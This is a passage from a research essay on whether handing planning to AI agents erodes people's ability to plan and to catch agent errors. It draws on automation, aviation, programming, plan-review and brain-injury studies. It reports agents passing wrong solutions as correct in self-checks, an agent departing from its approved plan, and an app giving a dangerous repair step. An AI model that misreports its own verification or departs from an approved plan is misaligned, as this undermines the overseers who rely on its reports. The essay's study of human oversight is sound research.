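Neither the amount of help nor inexperience explains the pattern. Pupils with the tutoring chatbot had more effective help during practice than those with the unrestricted one, yet they also did better in the exam. Novices at the support desk gained the most, while novices in the mathematics lessons ended up worse off.

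The results are better explained by which step the aid took over. People did worse afterwards when the aid had done the step that the later test required. The bold letters drew students' attention to what they later had to notice on their own. The unrestricted chatbot solved problems of the kind pupils then had to solve themselves in the exam. By contrast, the tutoring version left pupils to find the answers, and support-desk workers still had to read what the customer wanted and decide whether a suggestion fitted.

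| Case | What the aid did | What people still did | Result without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type for a rule (Fellers) | Noticed the right moment | Pressed the key | Worse than after unaided practice |
| Reminders in the circle task (Scarampi and Gilbert) | Held that trial's instructions | Set the reminders and moved the circles | No detectable effect |
| Unrestricted chatbot (Bastani and colleagues) | Solved the problem | Asked and copied | Worse than after unaided practice |
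| Tutoring chatbot (Bastani and colleagues) | Gave hints | Solved the problem | About the same as after unaided practice |
| Suggested replies (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | Drafted an answer | Judged and sent it | Better than before the tool |
| Marked growths (Budzyń and colleagues) | Helped with noticing | Searched, judged and removed growths | Worse than before, cause uncertain |

This explanation can account for people who end up no worse, but not for the support workers who got better. The suggestions they saw contained knowledge that many of them lacked, whereas a student who sees a double letter in bold learns nothing about double letters. Seeing good answers can't be enough by itself, because the unrestricted chatbot also showed pupils worked solutions. But a pupil could copy a solution and move on, while a support worker met the same complaints week after week, had to use the answer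 on a real customer, and soon found out whether it had worked. The workers probably learned from the suggestions because of this repetition and quick feedback. No experiment here varied these factors one at a time, so this reading of a handful of studies is plausible but could well be wrong.

An agent that plans a holiday is more like the unrestricted chatbot. It orders the steps itself and presents a finished itinerary, usually without showing which alternatives it rejected. The traveller may use it only twice a year and learn months after planning a trip that an hour was too short to change trains in Milan. Someone who uses an agent to plan software work every day is in a better position, because similar decisions recur and a bad plan often fails the same day. She could learn quite a lot from the agent's plans, provided she reads them closely enough to judge them before approving them.

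## Whether catching errors in a plan requires the ability to make one

Someone who lets an agent plan her software work can learn from its plans only if she can tell good ones from bad ones. The argument that delegation erodes judgement assumes that telling them apart requires the ability to plan. If that assumption is false, people could stop planning altogether and still oversee agents well.

### A travel plan with five planted errors

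Suppose a woman asks an agent to plan an October week in Italy for herself and her father, who is recovering from a hip operation. Before she sees the plan, an experimenter plants five errors in it.

| Error | What the plan contains | What she mainly needs to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | Three sights a day in four cities, although she wanted a restful week | Knowledge of her own aims |
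| Missing step | A visit to a museum that requires timed tickets, but no step for buying them | Planning skill, helped by domain knowledge |
| Impossible order | A hire car to collect in Verona at 10:00, after a train that arrives there at 11:30 | Attention |
| Outdated fact | A lake ferry that stopped running in September | Domain knowledge |
| Unneeded irreversible action | Non-refundable flights to buy today, although she has said that her father's surgeon decides on Friday whether he can fly | Planning skill |

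The person a plan is for is the best person to notice that it pursues the wrong goal, and she doesn't need to be good at planning to do so. R.P., who could state her goals but not act on them, might well have caught such an error in a plan for her own holiday. Noticing an impossible order, such as an activity scheduled before the train arrives, takes only attention when the plan gives both times. It would be harder if the plan gave only the train's departure time, because the traveller would have to work out the arrival herself.

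Whether a reviewer catches an outdated ferry listing in a travel plan depends on what she knows about the lake. Someone who lives on the shore would see the error at once, even if she were hopeless at planning, but an excellent planner who had never been there would miss it unless she looked up the timetable.

Planning skill matters most for catching the missing tickets and the problem with the flights. A missing step leaves no visible error in the plan, so she has to imagine arriving at the museum and work out what she would need by then. The flights also look fine, with the right dates and a good price, so she has to notice that the purchase can wait until Friday and consider what happens if the surgeon says no.

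The premise therefore seems to hold for only some kinds of error. Suppose a practised planner catches 80% of each kind of error. Someone out of practice still catches 80% of the wrong goals, impossible orders and outdated facts, but only 30% of the missing steps and unneeded irreversible actions. If all five kinds are equally common, her overall catch rate is 60%. In this invented example, she could remain a fairly good checker on average while missing most of the mistakes that would make her lose two flights.

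### Bainbridge's case for the premise

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about operators of industrial plants, makes the classic argument that overseers need the skills of the people they replace. Automation leaves these operators to monitor the system and take over when it fails. A more reliable system gives them less practice, yet they have to step in when something unusual has gone wrong and they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training people.

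Part of the argument is that people acquire the relevant knowledge by trying things and seeing the results, and recall it more easily if they use it often. Operators who learn the theory in a classroom without practical exercises probably won't understand or remember much of it. Bainbridge reported a worry that automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have the same skills. Similarly, a traveller who has been turned away from a museum without a ticket will check for tickets in an agent's plan, but her daughter, who has only ever approved agents' plans, may not think to.

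Operators also need an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing, made up of predictions and decisions rather than raw readings. It takes time to build, and operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly from an automatic system doesn't have this picture, however skilled she is.

Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people lose attention after about half an hour of watching a display on which very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

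The argument is most troubling when a system makes better decisions than its operators. If a company automates a decision because human judgement isn't good enough, a human has no sound basis for deciding which of the system's decisions to accept. Bainbridge called this task impossible. A traveller faces a mild version when an agent sends her from Milan to Venice by an odd route and she can't tell whether it is a mistake or a way around a strike.

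*Ironies of Automation* draws on earlier research but reports no experiment of its own, and some of its points depend on the operator having little time. A plant operator may have seconds to react, but a traveller can spend an evening on a plan before approving it. The point about knowledge applies best to reviewing plans, because more time doesn't help someone who doesn't know what to look for.

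### When checking is easier than making

People can catch some errors in a plan they could never have made. There are 5,040 possible orders in which to visit seven cities. Most travellers may be unable to find a good one, but anyone who can read a timetable can check whether the six connections in a proposed route are possible. This kind of checking depends on having a definite list of things to check. Checking the connections doesn't show whether the route is a good one or whether the plan has left out a step.

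Machines can also do some of the checking. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested how well ten agents checked their own work on computer terminal tasks. They almost always checked, and about 93% of the errors they reported were real. But on average they detected only 61% of their wrong solutions, with a range from 49% to 72%, and passed the rest as correct. They repaired only about half of the errors they detected, so about 30% of the wrong solutions were corrected.

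A separate checker might do better. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed runs by agents and found that in 72% of them, the record contained something that contradicted the error before the failure occurred. In 88% of those cases (more than 60% of all the failures), no agent acted on it. The controls that could address most of these failures were independent judges and fresh checks of the agent's working environment. Such a judge can sometimes catch an error by comparing two lines of a log, even if it couldn't do the task itself.

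Automatic checks are much less help if nobody has specified what to check for. A program can easily confirm that a train arrives before a hire car is due for collection. It can't tell that a traveller wants a restful week unless she has said so, and people often leave out such things because they seem obvious. Machines are therefore likely to take over finding the errors that require only attention or a current timetable to spot, while people will still have to find the ones that depend on their own aims and foresight.

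### Airline pilots without their automation

Airline pilots have supervised automation for decades, so they are a good group to test for the decline Bainbridge predicted. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, nearly three quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and guides it along the route.

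Few of the pilots practised flying by hand without automated guidance, and none practised navigating by radio beacons alone. Yet their hand-flying skills were mostly intact. During arrival, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude 10% of the time when flying from basic instruments and 2% of the time on autopilot, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Their navigation was much worse. Only one of the 16 completed an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing by radio beacon without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, six then failed to fly the published heading, and three descended below the published minimum altitude.

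The pilots still knew how to use the equipment, since 15 of the 16 could tune a beacon and fly to it. The serious errors came from failing to look at the chart, work out where they were and decide what had to happen next. People hand over similar work to a planning agent. Casner told Inside Science that pilots flying without automation have to build a picture of the flight in their heads and keep updating it.

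The researchers also made three instruments fail and secretly disabled the system that would normally have warned the pilots.

| Failed instrument | Pilots who noticed a problem | Pilots who cross-checked other instruments | Pilots who diagnosed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 |
| Heading indicator | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 |
| Airspeed indicators | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 |

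Catching most errors doesn't guarantee good oversight. The pilots noticed 47 of the 48 failures, but many of them handled the failures badly. Twelve followed the faulty altimeter away from their assigned altitude, including all five who had not cross-checked it. Fifteen followed the false airspeed readings until the stall warning went off.

Pilots who navigated poorly could still tell that something was wrong when instruments failed in the simulator. This is limited evidence against the strong claim that only people who can make a plan can catch errors in one. A broken altimeter soon conflicts with other instruments, but a badly planned route may not conflict with anything. Pilots in a simulator may also be expecting trouble.

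It is less clear whether automation caused the poor navigation. Casner and colleagues could not measure skill loss directly because they had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that had kept practising. They cite a 1971 study in which Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to proficiency and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots' hand-eye skills held up well, but cognitive skills such as recalling procedures had deteriorated significantly. Skill loss is therefore a plausible explanation for the poor navigation, although the pilots in the 1971 study had stopped flying altogether, whereas Casner's had been supervising automation.

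People who pay attention while supervising may preserve some skill. Casner and colleagues asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors when the computer was unavailable (a correlation of 0.56). The researchers suggest that the better pilots had kept up their skills by following what the computer was doing. But the study had only 16 pilots, so the true correlation could be much weaker. It could also arise because some people are less attentive in everything they do, including the test.

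### Programmers learning a new library

The pilots had once been able to navigate by hand. The best evidence on people who start using AI before they have learned a skill comes from *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 programmers to work with or without an AI assistant. All of them had used Python for more than a year, but none had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The programmers had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. The assistant was a chatbot that could see their code and write a complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

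The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.01). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The largest gap was on debugging questions, which asked programmers to find and diagnose errors in code. This gap matters most for oversight, because an overseer has to do the same with code that an agent has written. A likely reason for the gap is that programmers without AI typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and had to resolve them on their own. However, the researchers had not planned to compare types of question, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the overall result.

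Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups by how they used the assistant.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only conceptual questions and resolved errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
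| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Started with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the first three groups averaged about 69%, roughly the same as those who worked without AI, while the other 12 averaged about 33%. Asking for explanations may have protected people's learning, but these 24 people chose how to use the assistant, and those who were more curious or better prepared may have asked better questions. Anthropic says the analysis does not establish a causal link.

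The two people who scored 86% had the AI write their code but could still answer questions about it, apparently because they had taken the trouble to understand it. If a larger experiment found the same, it would count against the premise, since understanding a solution would be enough to judge it. But two people could easily have scored that well by chance. The people who scored lowest had mostly asked the AI to do their checking, so they got little practice at finding errors in the 31 minutes they spent on the tasks.

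The experiment measured how well people learned Trio, a library new to them, so the gap between 50% and 67% reflects missed learning rather than lost skill. The quiz also came immediately after the tasks, so it doesn't show what people would remember a month later. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to have a larger effect than a chatbot, because agents need even less from the user, but they did not test agents.

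### How well people review an agent's plan

The pilots and programmers had no agent's plan to review. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) is closer to the travel example. Its 248 participants were given an agent's plans for six everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm and booking flights. Three of the plans were good and three had flaws. Only about half of the participants could edit the plans, but all of them then said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result.

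The table covers the 127 people who could not edit the plans. The last column shows how often the agent succeeded when it carried out its own plan without help.

| Task | Quality of the plan (out of 5) | People who distrusted it | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging currency | 2 | 16% | 0% |
| Paying a credit card bill | 3 | 16% | 78% |
| Booking a television repair | 3 | 6% | 44% |
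| Setting alarms | 5 | 5% | 95% |
| Booking flights | 5 | 14% | 98% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | 5 | 19% | 6% |

On average, people distrusted flawed plans and good plans equally often, about 13% of the time. As a group, they could not tell the two apart, and they would have caught as many flawed plans by rejecting plans at random at the same rate.

This result needs some qualification. The researchers counted the credit card plan as flawed, but the agent still carried it out correctly 78% of the time, so people who trusted it were usually right about the outcome. The currency plan is a fairer test because it never worked, but its flaw was rather technical. It put the user's two transactions into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step. A tutorial had explained this rule, but someone good at managing money could still forget it.

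Letting people edit the plans did not help much. It raised the success rate for the currency task from 0% to between 10% and 13%, so most people still missed the flaw. It also made all three good plans worse on average. In the alarm task, for example, the success rate fell from about 92% to 79%.

He and colleagues did not measure how well their participants could plan, so the experiment can't show whether better planners caught more errors. But most adults can book a repair or set an alarm, and that evidently didn't make participants good at reviewing plans for such tasks. Experience with language models didn't seem to help either, since its correlation with how well people judged the plans was only 0.05. The agent used GPT-3.5, now a very old model. Current agents make fewer mistakes, but their plans are also more convincing, so the remaining mistakes may be no easier to spot.

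People miss errors even when they can follow everything an agent has done. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a technology company used an agent that operates a web browser. In one task, they had to find out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The task requires only a list of prices and some arithmetic, so a lack of planning skill is unlikely to be the main reason.

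The researchers later designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. People who wrongly accepted an answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. The studies had only 12 participants each, but they suggest that a sensible-looking plan can reassure people without helping them check the result.

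Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also found that people changed their minds about what counted as a correct answer as the agent worked. Users may therefore not know their own aims well enough to always catch a wrong goal. The woman planning a trip to Italy might realise that she wants a restful week only when she tries to fit in a fourth city. If people partly discover what they want by planning, handing over the planning could make even a wrong goal harder to catch. None of these experiments tested that possibility.

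People miss some errors because they don't stop to think. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks. One plan had a wrong step, one lacked an essential step, and one contained irrelevant steps. Before giving their final verdict, some people had to identify an assumption behind one of the steps, while others only had to click "Proceed".

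The question about assumptions reduced people's overreliance on the AI without making the work more demanding. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, and answering a short question is unlikely to have taught anyone to plan. So at least some people must have been able to judge the plans better than they did without a prompt. The experiment can't show which kinds of error are hardest to catch, because each kind appeared in a different task.

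### Developers who trust the plan

Many professional developers take shortcuts when overseeing agents, even though they know more about them than most people. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used agents at work, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. Several trusted the agent to follow its plan, so they checked the plan instead of examining the work closely.

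In He and colleagues' experiment, the plan for the trip to Japan got full marks, but when the agent carried it out, it usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Someone who had checked the plan perfectly would have approved it and usually still got the wrong trip. One of the developers had seen an agent make an important technical decision, forget it some hours later and make a different one. The developer then began writing much more detailed plans, which probably leave less room for such changes but still rely on the agent to follow them.

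Developers also treated passing tests as evidence that the code was correct. One argued that if the tests captured exactly what the designers wanted, nobody would need to read the code. People would still have to review the tests and take full responsibility for them, and they would need foresight to know what to test. The woman planning a trip to Italy could have a program check that nothing is bought before the surgeon decides, but only if she had already thought of that problem.

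The premise looks strongest when developers work with unfamiliar tools. One said that when an agent used a library they didn't know, they usually had to trust it. Another had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and said the code "looked legit". It worked, but someone with a month's experience of Go could easily miss an error that an expert would notice, even when reading carefully.

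Not every developer took shortcuts. One read and approved every line of code intended for serious use. Interviews also can't measure how many errors each reviewing habit lets through. These developers mostly gave agents small tasks, for which a quick look may have been enough.

### Lost skill, lost awareness and over-trust

The idea that catching errors in a plan requires the ability to make one is most plausible for errors that take foresight or specialist knowledge to spot. It is weak for errors that contradict something on the page, though people often miss those too. An overseer can miss an error because she lacks the skill to recognise it, has lost track of what is going on, or trusts the agent too much to look.

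Losing track means losing situation awareness, which Mitchell and colleagues define as perceiving and understanding the relevant state of the environment. One of the developers wanted to make a very small change, such as a different font size, to code that an agent had written. It took quite a while because the developer first had to work out how the code was organised. People learn how code fits together as they write it, so a developer who delegates the writing has to learn this afterwards. The delay therefore doesn't suggest that the developer had become a worse programmer.

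Over-trust includes automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. Mitchell and colleagues also describe "approval fatigue", in which users who must approve one action after another stop paying attention to what the actions are. Either can affect an overseer whose skills are intact, much like the students who did badly when promised reminders never came.

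These causes call for different remedies. People who have lost skill need practice, those who have lost awareness need time and information to catch up, and those who trust the agent too much need something that makes them stop and look. Extra planning practice would do little for a developer who reads only the agent's plan, and one who doesn't know Go would gain little from a prompt to look harder.

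The three problems can also cause one another. A pilot who trusts the computer lets her mind wander and loses track of the flight. If she does this for years, she may also lose the ability to navigate. A study that measures her only once will find all three problems but can't show which came first.

Researchers could separate the causes of missed errors by questioning people about them afterwards. Suppose a woman misses ten errors in an agent's plans. The researchers point to each faulty step and ask whether it is right, and she recognises four of the errors immediately. She had the skill and information to catch these, so she probably trusted the agent too much to look closely. The researchers then let her read a record of what the agent has done so far, and she recognises three more, which suggests that she had lost track of its work. She still can't see what is wrong with the last three,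 so she lacks the skill or knowledge to catch them. The researchers would need an earlier test to tell whether she ever had that ability. They would also have to ask about some correct steps, because otherwise she could get every answer right by calling every step wrong.

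## How far findings from brain-injury rehabilitation apply to users of agents

The pager trials followed people through weeks of everyday life, but none of the participants had an AI agent, so applying the results to agent users is an argument by analogy. Nobody in the trials clearly fell below their starting level after giving up a pager, though some lost the benefit it had given them. If the analogy holds, agent users may come to depend on their agents but will keep whatever planning ability they had before.

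Patients and agent users differ in at least five ways that could make this prediction too hopeful or too gloomy.

| Difference | Pager trials | AI agents | How the trials probably mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting ability | Impaired | Usually intact | Understate skill loss, overstate dependence |
| What the aid supplies | The patient's own intentions | New steps and choices | Understate skill loss |
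| Errors by the aid | Assumed to be absent | Expected | Unclear |
| Supervision | Staff and relatives | The user | Overstate skill loss, if the user really supervises |
| Length and breadth | Weeks, a few tasks | Possibly years, many tasks | Understate skill loss |

Patients with brain injuries had less ability to lose than healthy people. Those with traumatic brain injuries achieved about 47% of their chosen tasks before they had a pager. If disuse reduced everyone's ability by a tenth, these patients would fall to about 42%, while a healthy person who managed 90% would fall to 81%. A trial could easily miss the smaller drop. But an injury that impairs planning may also make routines harder to form, so healthy people might keep more of what an aid had taught them.

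People who use a pager also still have to put the steps in order themselves. An agent does this for its users, so the pager trials could miss a loss of that ability.

The trials scored patients on whether they did what they had planned, which makes sense only if the pager messages are right. If a doctor stopped a woman's evening tablet and nobody told the pager service, she would take the tablet when the pager beeped, and her diary would record a success. It is hard to say how an agent's errors would affect users' skills. Frequent errors might keep users alert, but few people will check a plan carefully after forty good ones in a row.

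Patients did not have to supervise their pagers, so the trials did not measure how often people catch errors. This is a more serious problem than any of the biases. Supervising an agent might preserve some skill, as supervising automation may have done for the pilots who kept their minds on the flight. If so, a user who reads every plan closely could lose less skill than the analogy with patients predicts.

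People may use agents for years, not weeks, and how many kinds of task they delegate may matter as much as how long they do it. Someone who stops planning holidays still plans dinners and work, and some of that practice may carry over. If agents take over those too, she has little left to practise on. People without brain injuries may also be inclined to delegate more. *Making technology work* found that 68–100% of them frequently used technology for purposes such as productivity, personal affairs and navigation, compared with 44–74% of people with brain injuries.

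On balance, the trials probably understate the risk of skill loss for agent users. This makes them less reassuring, but it isn't evidence that agent users lose skill.

### Whether good executive function protects healthy users

*Compensatory strategies for acquired disorders of memory and planning* reports that, in the pager trials, people with traumatic brain injuries kept more of the benefit if they had better executive function. Healthy people usually have better executive function than these patients, so perhaps they would keep even more.

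However, the patients kept habits they had formed while using the pager, such as taking a tablet after breakfast, whereas healthy users of agents would need to keep an ability they already had. Good executive function might help someone form a new routine without protecting an old skill from disuse. Planning is also harder to turn into a routine than taking tablets because, for example, the next trip may be to a different city with different trains.

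The correlation comes entirely from people with brain injuries, and the trend may not continue among healthy people. It could level off once someone's executive function is good enough to sustain a routine. The more direct evidence is more worrying, because the students who learned a rule less well after using reminders and the airline pilots who navigated badly without their computer presumably had sound executive function.

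A healthy person who loses her agent can decide to plan for herself and start practising, whereas R.P. struggled to start things even when she knew exactly what to do. Healthy users will therefore probably recover from dependence faster. But they have to realise they need to practise, and it is much easier to notice that an agent has stopped working than that it has made a subtle mistake.

### When a person and an aid count as one system

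Another reply to the worry about erosion is that withdrawal tests measure the wrong thing. In *The extended mind* (1998), the philosophers Clark and Chalmers argued that objects outside the head can be part of a person's mind. Their main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook. When he hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga hears about it too, recalls the address and walks there. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Clark and Chalmers conclude that he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked.

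On this view, testing Otto without his notebook is like testing Inga without part of her brain. Either would do worse, which shows only that the missing part contributed to their performance. Clark and Chalmers answer the objection that Otto could lose his notebook by pointing out that brains also fail temporarily, for instance during sleep or after too much alcohol. Their criterion is whether the information is easily available when the person needs it.

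The arithmetic supports them to some extent. If the invented woman who completes 75 of 100 tasks with an aid has it available for 99% of her tasks, and can do 45% of tasks unaided, she completes 74.7 in every hundred overall. If her unaided ability falls to 30%, she completes 74.55. Losing a third of her unaided ability therefore means she completes only about one fewer task in every 670. She would be in more trouble if the aid failed for a whole month, or just when she had something urgent to do. Clark shares part of this concern. According to New Scientist, he worries that relying on generative AI and other online services makes people vulnerable if those services become unavailable.

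Rehabilitation specialists have more practical reasons for accepting dependence. *Enhancing problem-solving in acquired brain injury* (Waterson, 2026) describes a World Health Organization framework that distinguishes a person's impairment from the daily activities she can perform and the roles she can take part in. A pager may let her take her medicine and see her friends without changing the impairment, so its value doesn't depend on how well she manages without it. Zemsky and Gillen likewise consider performance in daily tasks, such as cooking, a more meaningful focus for carers than the mental processes that standard tests assess.

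Relying on a device can also make people less reliant on others. *Service user experiences of using assistive technology*, an interview study with people who use such devices after brain injury, notes that the devices can reduce reliance on carers. For a man whose sister has been telling him when to wash, this may mean more privacy and freedom.

If an aid has become part of how someone thinks, taking it away also needs a good reason. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with a person's environment may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) similarly argues that disrupting an AI system someone reasons with requires a justification in proportion to the loss. It adds that users often have evidence institutions lack about whether their reliance is harmful. An employer who wanted staff to work without agents one week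 a month would have to show that the practice was worth the disruption.

These are persuasive arguments against treating dependence as a failure in itself. But they are strongest for aids that hold reliable information, and agents sometimes get things wrong.

### When the aid can be wrong

Clark and Chalmers also imagine Twin Otto, who mistakenly wrote in his notebook that the museum is on 51st Street. He walks there, and on their view he simply has a false belief about the museum's location. Rereading the notebook won't reveal the mistake, so he will probably discover it only when he can't find the museum.

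Four features make Otto's notebook a clear case of extended belief. He consults it constantly, can get at it easily, automatically accepts what he reads in it, and consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it down. Clark and Chalmers are less sure that the last is necessary. An agent on a phone can be as handy as a notebook, and its user may consult it just as often. But she hasn't already accepted the hotel it picks, and may never have heard of it. If she accepts its plans automatically, as Otto accepts his notes, she isn't overseeing it.

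*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* makes this point about language models in general. People shouldn't accept a model's output automatically, so someone who uses one well is consulting it, and it fails the original test for being part of her mind. The paper instead uses Hernández-Orallo and Vold's term "AI extenders", which doesn't require automatic acceptance. It warns that these systems can cause the ability they extend to atrophy, make users dependent, and give others a way to manipulate them.

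*AI as IA* (2025) discusses an extended-mind reply to the fear that people who outsource moral reasoning will lose the ability to do it. Suppose Theodore always carries a moral adviser on his phone and accepts its advice without hesitation. One could then say that the adviser is an extension of his mind, so its reasoning is authentically his. But he would have to hesitate to catch bad advice, so the reply works best when he oversees the adviser least.

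Even so, it is useful to judge a person and an agent together by how many bad plans they carry out, without deciding where the mind ends. If the user is the only check on the agent, a decline in her judgement matters just as much whether or not the agent counts as part of her mind.

Clark's recent work allows for this concern. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that humans naturally build thinking systems from biological and non-biological parts. But *Doom Researching* (2026) explains that Clark also calls for "extended cognitive hygiene", practices that help people ensure that what they delegate adds to their own thinking instead of degrading it. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) similarly accepts that people can reasonably trust AI, provided the trust is structured.

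Unlike a notebook, an agent can also act on its mistakes. Twin Otto, whose notebook has the wrong address for the museum, loses only a few minutes by walking to the wrong street. A traveller whose agent books non-refundable flights to the wrong city may lose the fare before she notices anything wrong.

### AI assistants for people with planning difficulties

Researchers have begun to test language-model assistants with people whose planning is impaired. Smart Steps AI is a phone app that adapts ChatGPT for people with brain injuries. The user asks a question aloud, and the app answers one step at a time, moving on when the user says "next".

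Waterson recruited 23 adults with moderate to severe brain injuries and executive difficulties, and asked them to solve five everyday problems with the app and five without it. Some of the problems involved planning a social event. When using the app, participants listened to its solution and then described their own. Two raters scored the participants' solutions without knowing which ones had followed use of the app.

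The app made no clear difference. On a scale of effectiveness from 1 to 7, the median score was 3.3 with the app and 3.7 without it. Solutions contained slightly more relevant steps with the app (3.02 compared with 2.72), but the difference was not quite significant even in a one-sided test (p = 0.057). The app couldn't reliably recognise three participants' speech, so the comparison covers only 20 people, too few to rule out a modest benefit.

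The raters scored what participants said afterwards, not what the app had said. Waterson suggests that participants may have chosen not to repeat the app's solutions, or forgotten parts of them, because the solutions were often long and many people with brain injuries have poor memories. The app might be more useful in real life, where people could carry out each step as they heard it. But the result shows that people can listen to a plan and still not come up with a better one themselves.

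Even so, 65% of participants felt that the app had helped their problem-solving. Some may have been polite because Waterson both ran the sessions and did the interviews, and others may have been impressed by a clever new device. If they meant what they said, their answers count against the idea that users are the best judges of their own reliance.

The experiment required a little supervision from users, although it didn't include planted errors. The app sometimes kept adding steps indefinitely, and these became less and less appropriate, so users had to tell it when they had heard enough. Waterson had to remind them to do so in about 14% of trials, including the practice trials. They learned to operate the app quickly, and the average number of prompts they needed fell from 4.3 per practice trial to 1.7 per experimental trial.

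The app made a more dangerous mistake during piloting. One practice question asked how to decide whether to repair or replace a broken microwave, and the app once told the user to take the microwave apart. A microwave can hold a dangerous electric charge even when it is unplugged. Waterson sensibly replaced the question, so we don't know how many participants would have recognised the danger.

*An exploration of the use of artificial intelligence to supplement activity performance* (McDonagh, O'Neill and Hynes, 2025), an earlier study of the same app, used an ABA design, introducing the app and then withdrawing it. Its one participant, a woman with frontal lobe damage, did a cooking and cleaning task. Her ability to do the steps in order improved across the phases, which looks like the effect of ordinary practice, and she showed no sign of depending on the app. But the app had hardly helped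 her, so she had little to lose when it was withdrawn. According to Waterson, it also left out safety and hygiene steps.

Research on ADHD, which often makes it hard to start tasks and stay focused, has relied mostly on what people say about AI tools. In *Extending LLM-based support for software engineers with ADHD* (2026), one participant liked how a tool could turn a big task into "here are the little things, and this is the next one". Others wanted it to notice when they became inactive. But participants also worried about over-reliance, particularly among less experienced developers. *It's Like Drinking from a Fire Hose* (2026) asked people with ADHD how they learn from videos. Five used AI, for example to turn a video into a summary or notes, but nine were hesitant. This was partly because they would have to check the output, which takes effort that ADHD makes hard to sustain.

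In a British survey, *Exploring Information Access in Aging Populations and Those With Dementia*, people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment were also less confident than healthy older adults in using generative AI independently (average ratings of 4.00 and 4.68) and in phrasing questions for it (3.23 and 3.86). Low confidence could make people more careful, or it could make them accept an answer because they doubt their own judgement. A review, *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia*, concludes that conversational AI is currently most credible as an addition to therapist-led treatment, with clinicians choosing suitable patients and monitoring how they respond.

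### When those who need an agent most can check it least

People with poor executive function have the most to gain from an agent that plans for them. They are probably also the worst at catching its errors, because noticing a missing step takes much the same foresight as planning one. Many people with brain injuries also have limited insight into their difficulties, so they may not realise that they need help checking the agent's plans.

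People with brain injuries may still have good reason to use agents, because the extra tasks they complete can outweigh the extra errors they miss. Suppose an agent makes four harmful errors in a hundred tasks. A healthy traveller catches three of them, and the agent raises the number of tasks she completes from 90 to 95, so she gains five tasks for the one error she misses. A traveller with a brain injury catches only one error, but the agent raises her total from 45 to 75, so she gains ten tasks for each of the three errors she misses.

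These numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on how serious the errors are. Thirty extra tasks are well worth three wasted bus journeys, but not one double dose of a dangerous medicine. It is also uncertain whether the most impaired people gain the most from AI. Waterson found no significant relationship between people's executive function and how much more effective the app made their solutions (correlation 0.19). With only 20 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6.

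An agent's errors might also last longer in someone with a poor memory. Gopi and colleagues describe training methods that are thought to draw on implicit memory, which works without conscious effort and often survives a brain injury. If the same process operates when people follow an agent, a person who hears the same faulty instruction every morning could learn it as a habit without remembering where it came from. No study has tested this, but if it is true, it would be a reason to correct such errors early.

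The pager services dealt with the problem by having relatives, carers and office staff do the checking. *From Checking to Sensemaking* (2025) proposes a similar role for carers when AI helps verify the tasks that people with dementia do. People who download an agent usually have no such support, whether or not they have a brain injury.

Having a carer check the plans also takes away some of the time and independence that the agent was supposed to provide. A sister who has to read every plan may find it quicker to make the plans herself. She could review only the riskiest steps, such as payments and changes to medicine, and let her brother decide about the rest. He may not be able to tell whether the agent has left out a step, but he probably knows better than she does how he wants to spend his Saturday.

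## Ways to keep people able to catch agent errors

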